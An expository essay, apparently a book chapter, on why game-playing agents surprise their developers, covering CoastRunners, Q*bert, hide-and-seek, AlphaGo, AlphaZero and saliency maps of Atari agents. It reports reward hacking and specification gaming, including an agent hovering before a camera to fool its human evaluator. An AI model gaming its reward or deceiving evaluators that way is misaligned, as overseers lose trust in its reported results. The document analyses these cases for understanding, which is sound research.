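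Another fix is to reward progress and subtract the same amount when progress is lost. If Φ(s) measures how far along the course position s is, a move from s to s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so a boat that circles back to where it began earns a total of zero. Krakovna and colleagues note that extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they have this form, called potential-based.

### The CoastRunners boat

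OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training agents, programs that act in a game or other environment, on a racing game called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games.

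In a boat-racing game, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, reaching them each time just as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the agent was an excellent racer, and would have had to watch the boat to see that it was circling for points instead of racing.

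OpenAI could then explain why circling scored well from the targets' positions and the fact that they reappeared. This did not require examining the network, and OpenAI did not investigate how the network timed its turns. The game's makers, not OpenAI, had designed the scoring, presumably for players who would want to finish regardless of points.

OpenAI suggested having agents imitate human players or adding human feedback. It thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. Agents can exploit human feedback too. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator.

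### A bug in Q\*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, wanted to know whether a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could match a more specialised one from OpenAI on eight Atari games. Their policy was a network with about 1.7 million weights that took in four recent screen images and chose a joystick movement. An evolution strategy can improve such a network without a value estimate and without calculating how each weight affected the result. In each round, theirs made 798 copies of the network, added different random noise to the weights of each, and had every copy play one game. It then moved the original weights towards those of the 50 highest scorers:

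θ_{t+1} = θ_t + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ is the noise in the best copy, ε₂ the noise in the second best, and so on. σ sets the size of the noise, and the w's give better copies more influence, so the best counts nearly 400 times as much as the fiftieth. The method resembles Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing in backgammon, but it tests hundreds of challengers at a time instead of one.

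In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours, while an enemy called Coily chases them. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found two odd strategies when they inspected the trained agents' play. In one, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until Coily was beside it and jumped off the pyramid, and Coily followed. The agent lost a life, but killing Coily earned enough points for a new one, so it could repeat this indefinitely.

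The second agent completed the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level, but the cubes blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, "for a reason unknown to us", the three researchers wrote. The same network did this in only 8 of 30 test games, which differed in how long it had to wait before its first move. Its average over all 30 was 263,242 points. Two other networks, trained in the same way from different random starts, averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

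Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers compare learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether a high score came through a loophole. The million points were a success by that standard, but they are poor evidence that the network had learned to play Q\*bert well.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly different account, although Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-authored both papers. It says that the game failed to count the agent's jump as a lost life. It also describes the second bug as previously unknown and says that the game's original developers were unaware of it.

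Knight, in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug*, reports that Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade original, thought the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right". But the agent had played a home version that Davis had not written, and he said he couldn't say much about it. He doubted that the arcade game would do the same.

Players of the Atari 2600 version knew more about the bug. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on the AtariAge forum, some suspected a fault in the emulator, the software that imitates the old console, but a player called FujiSkunk recognised the bug from his own games. He had never managed to trigger it reliably, but thought that it required moving the joystick during the end-of-level bonus while Coily was still on the board. An emulator fault is unlikely, because another player, gsampson35, then reported reproducing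 the bug on a real console by following the agent's route, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and moving again.

A hobbyist called ChildOfCv gave the most detailed explanation in July 2020, in a thread begun by LS650 (2018). The console's memory holds the bonus countdown timer immediately after a list of the enemies' horizontal positions. A separate, known bug sometimes moves Coily two squares at once. If that put him one row below the bottom of the pyramid, the game would keep writing his position over the timer, so the timer would never reach zero and the level would never end. ChildOfCv had not yet tested this and called it just a theory.

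Even if he is right, his theory explains the cartridge's behaviour but not why the same weights triggered the bug with eight starting delays and missed it with 22 others. The network may have learned a fixed routine that needed lucky timing, or something more responsive to Coily's position. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not test either possibility.

Some of their other agents played badly. In Seaquest, the agent sank to the sea floor and fired left and right until its oxygen ran out. This wasn't specification gaming, because the agent could have scored more by surfacing for air. Training had got stuck on an easy, mediocre policy.

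### The tic-tac-toe player

Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions by researchers who use simulated evolution. They chose the anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often such surprises occur. One of the game cases dates from 1997, when Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students submitted programs based on search, but one entry was an evolved neural network whose encoding of moves allowed a very wide range of coordinates.

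Networks that opened with a move extremely far away won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The student had designed the encoding for flexibility and had not planned this use. Once somebody found the cause, it fully explained the wins without any need to examine the evolved weights.

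During development of the video game NERO, robots that were supposed to learn to walk around walls evolved a wiggle that let them walk up them instead. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the game engine. After they fixed it, the robots walked around the walls.

### Hide-and-seek

In those cases somebody eventually found a mistake that a programmer could correct. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes surprises in an environment the researchers had built themselves, and it is harder to say whether all of these were mistakes. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could grab the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move during the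 first 96. At each step after that, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score, and neither team earned points for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents learned by self-play, so each side's new strategy gave the other a new problem. They went through six phases:

| Phase | Games played so far | New behaviour |
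|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From early in training | Hiders run away and seekers pursue them |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers push a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort |
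| Surf defence | About 458 million | Hiders lock every box before building |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also reports that the team had predicted chasing and forts and that none of the first four phases surprised them. They believed ramp defence would be the last phase, but the seekers then began to surf. OpenAI wrote in its own post about the experiment that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

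Baker and colleagues could explain surfing by a rule they had written. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, and it could do this even when it was not standing on the ground. An agent on top of a box could therefore grip the box and move it along with itself.

The scores were a poor guide to the agents' behaviour. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often lacked the time to lock every box. The researchers also tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked, but surfing showed up only as a slight increase in box movement, which alone could have had many causes. They thought that judging such agents by eye would become impractical in larger environments, and that designing adequate statistics would become difficult and costly.

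Packt Hub lists several other tricks from the same project. Some hiders used a flaw in the contact physics to remove the ramps from the arena. Some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Before the researchers penalized leaving the play area, a hider would, in rare cases, take a box and run away with it endlessly.

One of the biggest surprises came in a variant of the hide-and-seek game and involved no reported flaw in the physics. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets around the middle of the arena and rewarded the hiders only for keeping the seekers from eating them. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation period and walled them in with boxes, which the researchers called "completely surprising to us". This protected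 the food as the reward required, arguably more efficiently than a large fort would have. It counts as specification gaming only if the designers' real aim was to see large forts, which they had hoped for but not rewarded.

The researchers knew less about what the networks had learned. They gave the agents five tests with the same kinds of object, and agents already trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than two comparison groups on three of them. On the two construction tests, agents from the first phase, which had never used a tool, did about as well as agents from later phases, which had learned to build forts. Baker and colleagues conjectured that the networks stored their skills in an entangled form that was hard to reuse.

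Another test was in effect a probe. The agent watched six boxes slide out of sight to the left or right, and the researchers used a small classifier to predict from the network's memory how many had gone each way. The classifier did extremely well with networks from the first phase and much worse with later ones. As with any failed probe, this does not prove that the later networks had lost the information. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether they organised their knowledge as humans do.

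### What did the developers fail to understand?

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task, in which they include the training environment, and not to any flaw in the learning algorithm. If so, these cases show that developers had overlooked something in a scoring rule, an old cartridge, a rival's program or a physics simulator. They would then say little about how well anyone understood the trained networks. (Agents that received a correct reward and still learned a different goal are another matter, because no change to the score would have helped.)

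This explanation of why the behaviour scored well seems right. A person who cared only about points would also circle in the lagoon, and gsampson35 exploited the Q\*bert bug without knowing any of the network's weights. Under the rough checks for the source of a surprise, these examples suggest that it was the game or the reward.

The account is weaker on prediction, because developers also failed to foresee which flaw the training would find. An anecdote from Lehman and colleagues, about simulated creatures rather than a game, shows that knowing about one loophole may not be enough to foresee another. Peter Krcah tried to breed jumping creatures by measuring the greatest height of each creature's centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. To close this loophole, he instead measured how far the creature's originally lowest block rose from the ground, which a motionless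 tower could not improve. Some creatures' scores increased nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that they were exploiting the new measure. They were long poles with a heavy head that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, in which people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome, so readers may feel that they would have spotted this.

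The Q\*bert scores are better evidence, because the game and the reward were the same each time. Of three networks trained by the same method, only one averaged close to 263,000 points. Even with a complete description of the cartridge, Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not have predicted which run would find the bug. Similarly, hide-and-seek agents trained with smaller batches of experience did not learn ramp defence in the games allotted. By the rough check for learned weights, the behaviour therefore came partly from training. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses, so a reward that has caused no trouble so far may cause some after an upgrade. Their point is also relevant to the language models that have since broken the rules of games.

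This reply does show that a developer may not know where training will lead, and could not have learned it by reading the game's code. A developer can be ignorant of this before any trained network exists. How a trained network recognises a reappearing target or times a jump is a separate question, which the reports on these cases hardly addressed.

Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move 37 at the desirable end of the same spectrum as these exploits, and say they have no objective way to separate good surprises from bad ones. But AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which is what its designers wanted, so a faulty score cannot explain the move.

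## AlphaGo and AlphaZero, 2016 to 2018

AlphaGo's reward was +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing, so it could hardly score well without winning. Its games also had no physics engine or old cartridge with bugs to exploit. Its odd moves therefore had to come mostly from the search or the learned weights. Figures that DeepMind released from the 2016 match against Lee Sedol show part of what each contributed.

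In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player removes a group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are far too many possible games to search in full.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

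*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. DeepMind first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from an internet Go server to predict a strong human player's next move, which it did correctly 57% of the time. The researchers then improved a copy of the network through self-play, and the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. But the original worked better in AlphaGo's search, presumably because people consider a more diverse range of promising moves, so the search started from a prediction of what a person would play.

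A second network produced the value estimate. Its first version, trained on whole human games, memorised their results instead of learning to judge new positions. The researchers replaced those games with 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy had played against itself. The network therefore predicted how the game would end if two copies of that policy finished it, which could differ from how it would end against Lee.

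AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, a series of simulated continuations from the current position. At each position s that it has already explored, a simulation follows the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploration. The bonus grows with P, the policy network's prior probability for the move, and with N(s), the total number of visits to all moves from that position. It shrinks as N(s, a), the number of visits to this move, increases. The constant c was 5 in the match against Fan Hui.

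When a simulation reaches the edge of the explored tree, the value network predicts the outcome from that position, and a fast, much cruder policy plays the game out to the end. The program averages the two results and uses the average to update Q for every move along the path. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits, because an outlier can distort a move's average value more easily than its visit count.

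### Move 37

Lee had won 18 international titles when he met AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players usually do this closer to the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, which is traditionally thought to give the opponent too much territory between the stone and the edge. Lee took unusually long to reply. One speaker on Google Arts & Culture claimed that "no experienced human player would ever have played it".

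AlphaGo won the game, but move 37 may not have been the reason. The professional An Younggil thought that Lee had answered the move exquisitely and that the lead changed hands several times before the endgame, but Lee said he had never felt ahead.

The developers had good records of AlphaGo's searches to consult. Silver and colleagues had already published an example from an informal game against Fan Hui. For each candidate move, it showed the policy network's probability, the value network's forecast, the averages from the search and the share of simulations that had tried the move. It also showed the continuation the search had explored most. Fan Hui replied with a different move from the one AlphaGo had predicted, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the predicted move.

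Google announced after the match that, according to its data, move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a human player's choice. The speaker on Google Arts & Culture attributed the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations. It probably came from the policy network, which had learned to predict human moves. But the network had learned from online players, most of them well below Lee's standard. Its 57% success rate measured how often its first choice was right, which is little evidence that moves it gave a 1 in 10,000 chance were played about once in 10,000 times.

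A search can still reach a move with such a low prior. With c at 5, the bonus for a move that it has not yet tried is:

after 10,000 visits to the position: 5 × 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.05

after 1,000,000 visits: 5 × 0.0001 × √1,000,000 = 0.5

On AlphaGo's scale, 0.05 corresponds to 2.5 percentage points of winning chance and 0.5 to 25. A long search could plausibly reach a million visits, because each processor thread could play about 1,000 games to the end every second and the larger version of AlphaGo had 1,202 processors.

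Suppose the favourite move has a prior of 0.5, an average value of 0.1 and 60% of the visits. After 10,000 visits its bonus is about 0.04, for a total of 0.14. If the program counts the untried move's value as zero, that move's total is 0.05, so the search does not choose it. The totals become equal at about 55,000 visits, when the search first tries the unlikely move.

If the evaluations of the positions after the unlikely move keep averaging 0.2, all further simulations go to that move, and it overtakes the favourite before the total reaches 90,000. If they average −0.1, the move receives two visits out of a million. The search can therefore check a move to which the policy network gives a very low probability, because it spends few simulations on the move if the evaluations are poor.

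The values in this example are invented, and the version that played Lee may have used a different constant. AlphaGo also adjusted the policy network's probabilities before using them as priors. The formula in the 2016 paper raises each probability to the power of 0.67, which would turn 0.0001 into about 0.002, and then rescales them all to add up to 1. If the published figure was the network's raw output, the search could have reached move 37 much sooner.

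AlphaGo would almost certainly not have played the move without search, so by the rough check for the source of a surprise, the search was responsible. But the search gave the move more visits only because the positions after it received good evaluations, which came largely from the learned weights. The developers could read these evaluations in the log, but not which features of the board had led the value network to them.

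Some of AlphaGo's other surprising moves in the game had a simpler explanation. Commentators thought move 167 was a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance. The developers explained that the program chose moves without regard to the margin of victory. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Someone who knew how AlphaGo was rewarded could have expected moves like this without examining its weights, though not necessarily at move 167.

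### Move 78

Lee lost the first three games, and by the middle of the fourth many commentators thought he was losing again. With move 78 he wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre. Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating on the match, called the move "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win, according to the Korean news site beSUCCESS. Google's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move was again 1 in 10,000.

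Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, described the failure on Twitter the same day. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports him saying that AlphaGo went wrong on move 79 but thought it was doing well until move 87. He then clarified that by words like "thought" he meant only the output of the value network, which estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87.

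The team therefore knew within hours when the estimate had failed, but this did not tell them why. In remarks that beSUCCESS published after the game, DeepMind said it had come to Seoul because it was hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone.

David Ormerod, who analysed the match for a Go website, suspected a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which can neglect an important continuation because it looks irrelevant at first. The selection formula makes this plausible because it also governs the opponent's replies inside the tree, and the search can visit a reply only after choosing AlphaGo's preceding move. In a branch with 10,000 visits, Lee's move would have had a bonus of only 0.05. The search overcame a low prior for AlphaGo's move 37, but the same low prior could have led it to overlook move 78.

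This can't be the whole explanation, because the value estimate was still about 70% on the turn after Lee played the move, when AlphaGo no longer needed to find it. The search may then have neglected Lee's best follow-ups as well. The error may also have come from the value network's training. The network had learned from games between copies of AlphaGo's own policy, and if neither copy would find the right continuation for White, Black would usually win such positions in training. A 70% forecast might have been roughly correct for those copies but badly wrong for Lee. Testing this would have required replaying the position many times while controlling each side's moves, because the value network's output alone isn't enough to tell.

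In a question session on Reddit in October 2017, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, called a fault of this kind a "delusion". He said that in some games the program would systematically misunderstand the board, and that this could last for many moves. The team had become aware of such delusions before the match, he said, but this doesn't mean they could have predicted which positions would cause them.

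The team had the most success correcting the problem by using less human knowledge of Go and relying more on reinforcement learning, although Silver said it had been tempting to add more knowledge. He believed that this approach had finally removed the delusions. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. This is excellent evidence of strength but weaker evidence that no delusions remained, because even the best professionals might not reach the positions that expose them. Researchers later found serious weaknesses in other superhuman Go programs by deliberately searching for them.

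The developers could be unsure about a move even after a win. After AlphaGo won the fifth game, Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that one of its early moves had looked like a mistake but could have been "a creative and effective new move". People had looked for AlphaGo's error when it lost the fourth game and for its insight when it played move 37 and won. The result affects how people interpret a strange move, even when they know no more about how the program chose it.

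### Learning Go without human games

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without human games, starting from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that learned from the program's own searches, as AlphaZero's later did. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, using 1,600 simulations per move.

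The researchers used the word "surprisingly" for two of their results, one of which was how quickly AlphaGo Zero improved. After 36 hours of training, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that older version by 100 games to 0 under the time controls of the Seoul match.

The other surprise was how late in training AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders, after it had already learned a good deal about openings, territory and the life and death of groups. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends to escape, and the first player immediately threatens the longer chain again. The chase can zigzag across the whole board, and it ends in a capture at the edge unless the escaping player already has a stone in its path. Human beginners learn ladders early because the same two moves repeat, and they can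 often follow the diagonal by eye to see where it leads.

The earlier AlphaGo had not needed to learn ladders. Its inputs, which Silver and colleagues listed in 2016, included two, computed by ordinary code, that indicated whether a move would capture a stone in a ladder or help one escape. AlphaGo Zero received only the positions of the stones, and without the hand-written help, its network found ladders difficult to learn.

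One likely reason is that a ladder can depend on a stone at the other end of the board, while the first layer of the network combines information only from neighbouring points. A search could follow the ladder move by move, but each simulation would have to continue the chase for dozens of moves before the result became clear. Early in training, the policy has not yet learned to recommend the next move, so most simulations would depart from the chase before it ended. If this is right, the surprise came from how the network and its training interacted with ladders, rather than from anything in the rules of Go that makes ladders an advanced subject.

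Silver and colleagues also followed AlphaGo Zero's games through training. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours it was playing for influence and territory, and after 70 it could fight several battles at once. It discovered corner sequences common among professionals, but later preferred variations that nobody had known.

DeepMind compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design that had learned from human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting people's moves, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. DeepMind inferred that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a qualitatively different strategy from human players. In the original AlphaGo's log, a low prior marked a move that people rarely play. AlphaGo Zero's priors came from its own searches, so it could give a high prior to a move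 that would astonish a professional, and nothing in the log would show that the move was unusual.

Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reports that professionals were already trying AlphaGo's unorthodox openings in tournaments, even though nobody fully understood how some of them led to victory. One was an early invasion of a corner at the 3-3 point, beneath an opponent's stone. The experiments had not produced consistent wins, perhaps because people did not know how to follow up the invasion.

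In backgammon, by contrast, players adopted TD-Gammon's opening split and did well with it. Copying a move isn't enough if the move is good only for a player who can handle the positions that follow. The value of the 3-3 invasion may have depended partly on AlphaGo's skill in later positions, and that skill was in its weights and search.

### AlphaZero's sacrifices in chess

DeepMind extended the method to chess with AlphaZero, which beat Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing 72. Chess players paid most attention to its sacrifices. AlphaZero would give up a pawn or a piece with no quick way to win the material back, apparently in return for more active pieces or a cramped opponent.

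Observers described this style in contradictory ways. Hassabis said in December 2017 that AlphaZero played neither like a human nor like a program but in a third, "almost alien" way. Kasparov, writing in *Science* a year later, was pleased that it had a dynamic, open style like his own. He also argued that most programs reflect the priorities and prejudices of their programmers, whereas AlphaZero's style reflected the truth because it had taught itself.

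The games are not enough to establish Kasparov's second claim, because they show only that the sacrifices worked against one version of Stockfish under the conditions of one match. DeepMind also released only ten of the games at first, all wins for AlphaZero, so early judgements about its style were based on a favourable selection.

Part of the difference in style came from how the two programs were built. Stockfish's developers had written material into its evaluation, so a sacrifice began with a penalty that other features or a deep search had to offset. AlphaZero's training loss rewarded accurate predictions of the result and had no term for material. Its designers could therefore explain why the program was free to give up a piece. To explain a particular sacrifice, they would have needed to know which features of the position outweighed the piece in the network's evaluation, and researchers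 only began to look for chess concepts inside AlphaZero some years later.

### Two views of what people can know

Lillicrap and Kording argued in 2019 that the parts of a trained network people can understand are its design and learning rule. On this view, an explanation of AlphaGo's move 37 should describe how DeepMind built and trained the program, because there may be no compact explanation in terms of its weights.

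Much of the evidence from these programs supports the view that surprising play can be explained by how a program was designed and trained, without inspecting its network's weights. The reward explains the apparently careless move 167, and the use of human games explains why the prior for move 37 was so low. AlphaZero's sacrifices carried no built-in penalty because it had no material term.

Ladders are a harder case for this view. AlphaGo Zero's developers wrote its design and learning rule and so knew both completely, but the order in which the program learned still surprised them. Lillicrap and Kording could reply that understanding a procedure does not require foreseeing all its results, as Turing had said about his own machines. That is fair, but it makes their kind of understanding less useful to a developer who wants to know what a program has failed to learn. AlphaGo's developers,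 for example, could not have found the position after move 78 from their knowledge of its training alone.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people cannot foresee exactly what a mind much more intelligent than theirs would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, drew on this argument but added that people may still foresee the outcome. For example, a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can rightly expect to lose.

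He illustrated this in 2008 with a thought experiment. Suppose a weak player assigns a probability to each move a grandmaster might make, and a machine picks moves at random with those probabilities. The machine's moves are as hard to predict as the grandmaster's, but nobody would expect the machine to win. Believing that the grandmaster is strong therefore involves a belief about the outcome the moves lead to, as well as any forecast of the moves.

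AlphaGo's policy network estimated how likely a strong human player was to choose each possible move. In tests by Silver and colleagues, the network on its own had a rating of 1,517, while the complete program running on a single computer had a rating of 2,890. On this scale, a player rated 230 points higher than its opponent wins 79% of the time, so with a lead of 1,373 points the complete program would have won nearly every game against the network.

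Yudkowsky's view also fits AlphaGo Zero's 100 wins over the earlier version. Anyone who had seen its rating after 72 hours could have predicted the winner without being able to suggest a single move. But such a prediction is only as reliable as the evidence about which player is stronger, and there may be little evidence for a new program. Before the match in Seoul, people did not know which player was stronger, and Google wrote that AlphaGo's four wins had come "to everyone's surprise, including ours". AlphaGo had won all five formal games against Fan Hui but lost two of their five informal games, which used shorter time limits.

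Believing that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee meant expecting it to win most games, not every game. Someone who correctly believed this after three games would have bet on AlphaGo in the fourth and lost. They could not have used that belief to predict Lee's wedge in the centre, or to explain why the value network's forecast stayed near 70% for eight moves afterwards.

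## Maps of what Atari agents respond to, 2016 to 2020

AlphaGo combined networks with search, so an odd move could have come from either. DeepMind's earlier Atari agents used a single network and no search. The network received the last four screen images and assigned a value to each joystick action, and the agent took the action with the highest value. Surprising behaviour could come only from the game, the reward or the learned weights.

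*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the method, citing the success of self-taught backgammon twenty years earlier as one reason to try it. The method became known as the deep Q-network, or DQN. Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of all the future reward that will follow action a in situation s. Training moves this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just earned, s′ is the next situation, and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. As in the tic-tac-toe example, a later estimate corrects an earlier one.

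DeepMind used the same design and settings for DQN across 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN performed at over 75% of a professional human player's level in more than half of them. Plaat notes that each game needed its own training because a network trained on one game could not play another well.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns the player points. DQN learned to clear a narrow gap at one end of the wall and send the ball through it, so that the ball bounced between the ceiling and the top of the wall, removing bricks with almost no use of the paddle. Kumaran and Hassabis counted this among DQN's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". Jacobson (2015) reported in *Artificial intelligence program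 teaches itself to play Atari games* that the research team "hadn't thought of" it.

The popular interpretation was that the agent had discovered a strategy. In a typical account, Discover's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, the computer "finds and exploits the optimal strategy" after 600 episodes. *Graying the Black Box* (Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) gave a more technical account, describing a hierarchical policy that first carves the tunnel and then keeps the ball above the bricks for as long as possible.

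The advantage of digging a tunnel in Breakout is easy to explain, and anyone who thought about the game for long enough could see it without looking at the agent's weights. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) notes that human players dig tunnels too. To this extent, DeepMind's researchers had overlooked something about the game.

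But "discovered a strategy" may also mean that the network recognises a half-finished tunnel and steers the ball towards it, which is a claim about the weights. A simpler process could produce similar play. DQN begins training with random actions, and some early games will open a gap by accident. A ball that gets through earns many points quickly, so training raises the value the network assigns to screens with a gap, and later to the screens that usually come before them. At the 1% discount from the boat-race example, points 100 steps away still count for 37% of their value. The agent could come to favour the shots that open a gap without representing a tunnel as something to build.

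### Blurring the screen

One way to investigate is to find out which parts of the screen affect the network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) for agents they had trained, whose networks produced both a policy and a value estimate. They blurred the screen one small patch at a time and measured how much the output changed. In the resulting saliency map, the brightest places are those where blurring changed the output most.

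If I is the original image and A is a blurred copy of it, the image with a blur around the point (i, j) is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

M is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that are highest at (i, j) and fall away around it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The image is therefore blurred near the point and almost unchanged elsewhere. The saliency of the point for the policy is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

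where π is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible actions before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose the scores for left, right and stay are 2, 1 and 0, and a blur over the ball changes them to 1, 1.5 and 0. The differences are 1, −0.5 and 0, so the saliency is ½ × (1 + 0.25) = 0.625. A blur over an empty corner that leaves the scores unchanged gives 0. The researchers tested every fifth pixel in each direction, which comes to 256 blurs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. They made a second map in the same way for the value estimate.

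Because the formula squares the differences, a bright patch does not show which action the patch favoured. A patch can also be bright without affecting the agent's choice. If a blur raises all three scores by 1, the saliency is 1.5, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the gaps between the scores. Greydanus and colleagues used the scores rather than the probabilities because the scores gave sharper maps.

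In Breakout, the researchers expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the value map showed little activity in one frame, but 20 frames later it was bright at the far left of the wall and stayed bright there for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters a "tunneling mode". The map shows that the value estimate had become sensitive to that part of the wall. This could be because the network had switched to a plan, or because the wall there had become thin enough for the ball to break through soon.

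### An agent that read the answers

Greydanus and colleagues also tested their maps on agents they had trained to succeed for known reasons. They added a row of dots across the top of each frame to encode the action a strong "expert" agent was most likely to choose. They trained one set of agents to predict the expert's choice from these frames, so those agents could succeed by reading the dots. They trained a control set in the same way but with random dots, so the control agents could use only the game itself to predict the expert's choice.

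After three million frames of training, all agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play. Their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested, Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. Without the maps, 11 students correctly chose the control agent and 15 chose the agent that relied on the dots. With the maps, 18 chose the control agent and eight chose the other. The remaining five could not tell in either case. Since the students always saw the maps second, some of the improvement may have come from watching the same play twice.

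This is good evidence that a saliency map can locate a cue the network relies on. But this case was unusually easy to interpret, because the dots were always in the same place and had only one use. Once a viewer knew that the agent relied on them, there was little left to explain. A response to a gap in a Breakout wall is harder to interpret, because a network might respond to the gap for many reasons.

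### Pinball without flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues took their title from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his trainer's reactions. They wanted to find programs that succeed for similarly unintended reasons. Their heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which does not alter the image. It begins with the network's output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share:

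R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

R is the relevance of a unit in the network, and z_ij is how much unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. The map therefore shows how much each pixel contributed to the output, whereas a blur map shows how much the output changes when the area around the pixel is blurred.

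They applied the method to a DQN agent that played Atari's Video Pinball better than people do. After extensive training, the heatmaps concentrated on a few pixels around high-scoring switches and no longer marked the flippers, the paddles that keep the ball from falling out at the bottom. The researchers then looked at the games behind these maps and found that the agent steered the ball by nudging the table and did not use the flippers at all. It first sent the ball four times through a passage at the top right, which earned an extra ball, and then moved to a passage at the top left, where it could keep scoring indefinitely. It did this without triggering a tilt, the game's penalty for shaking the table too hard or too often.

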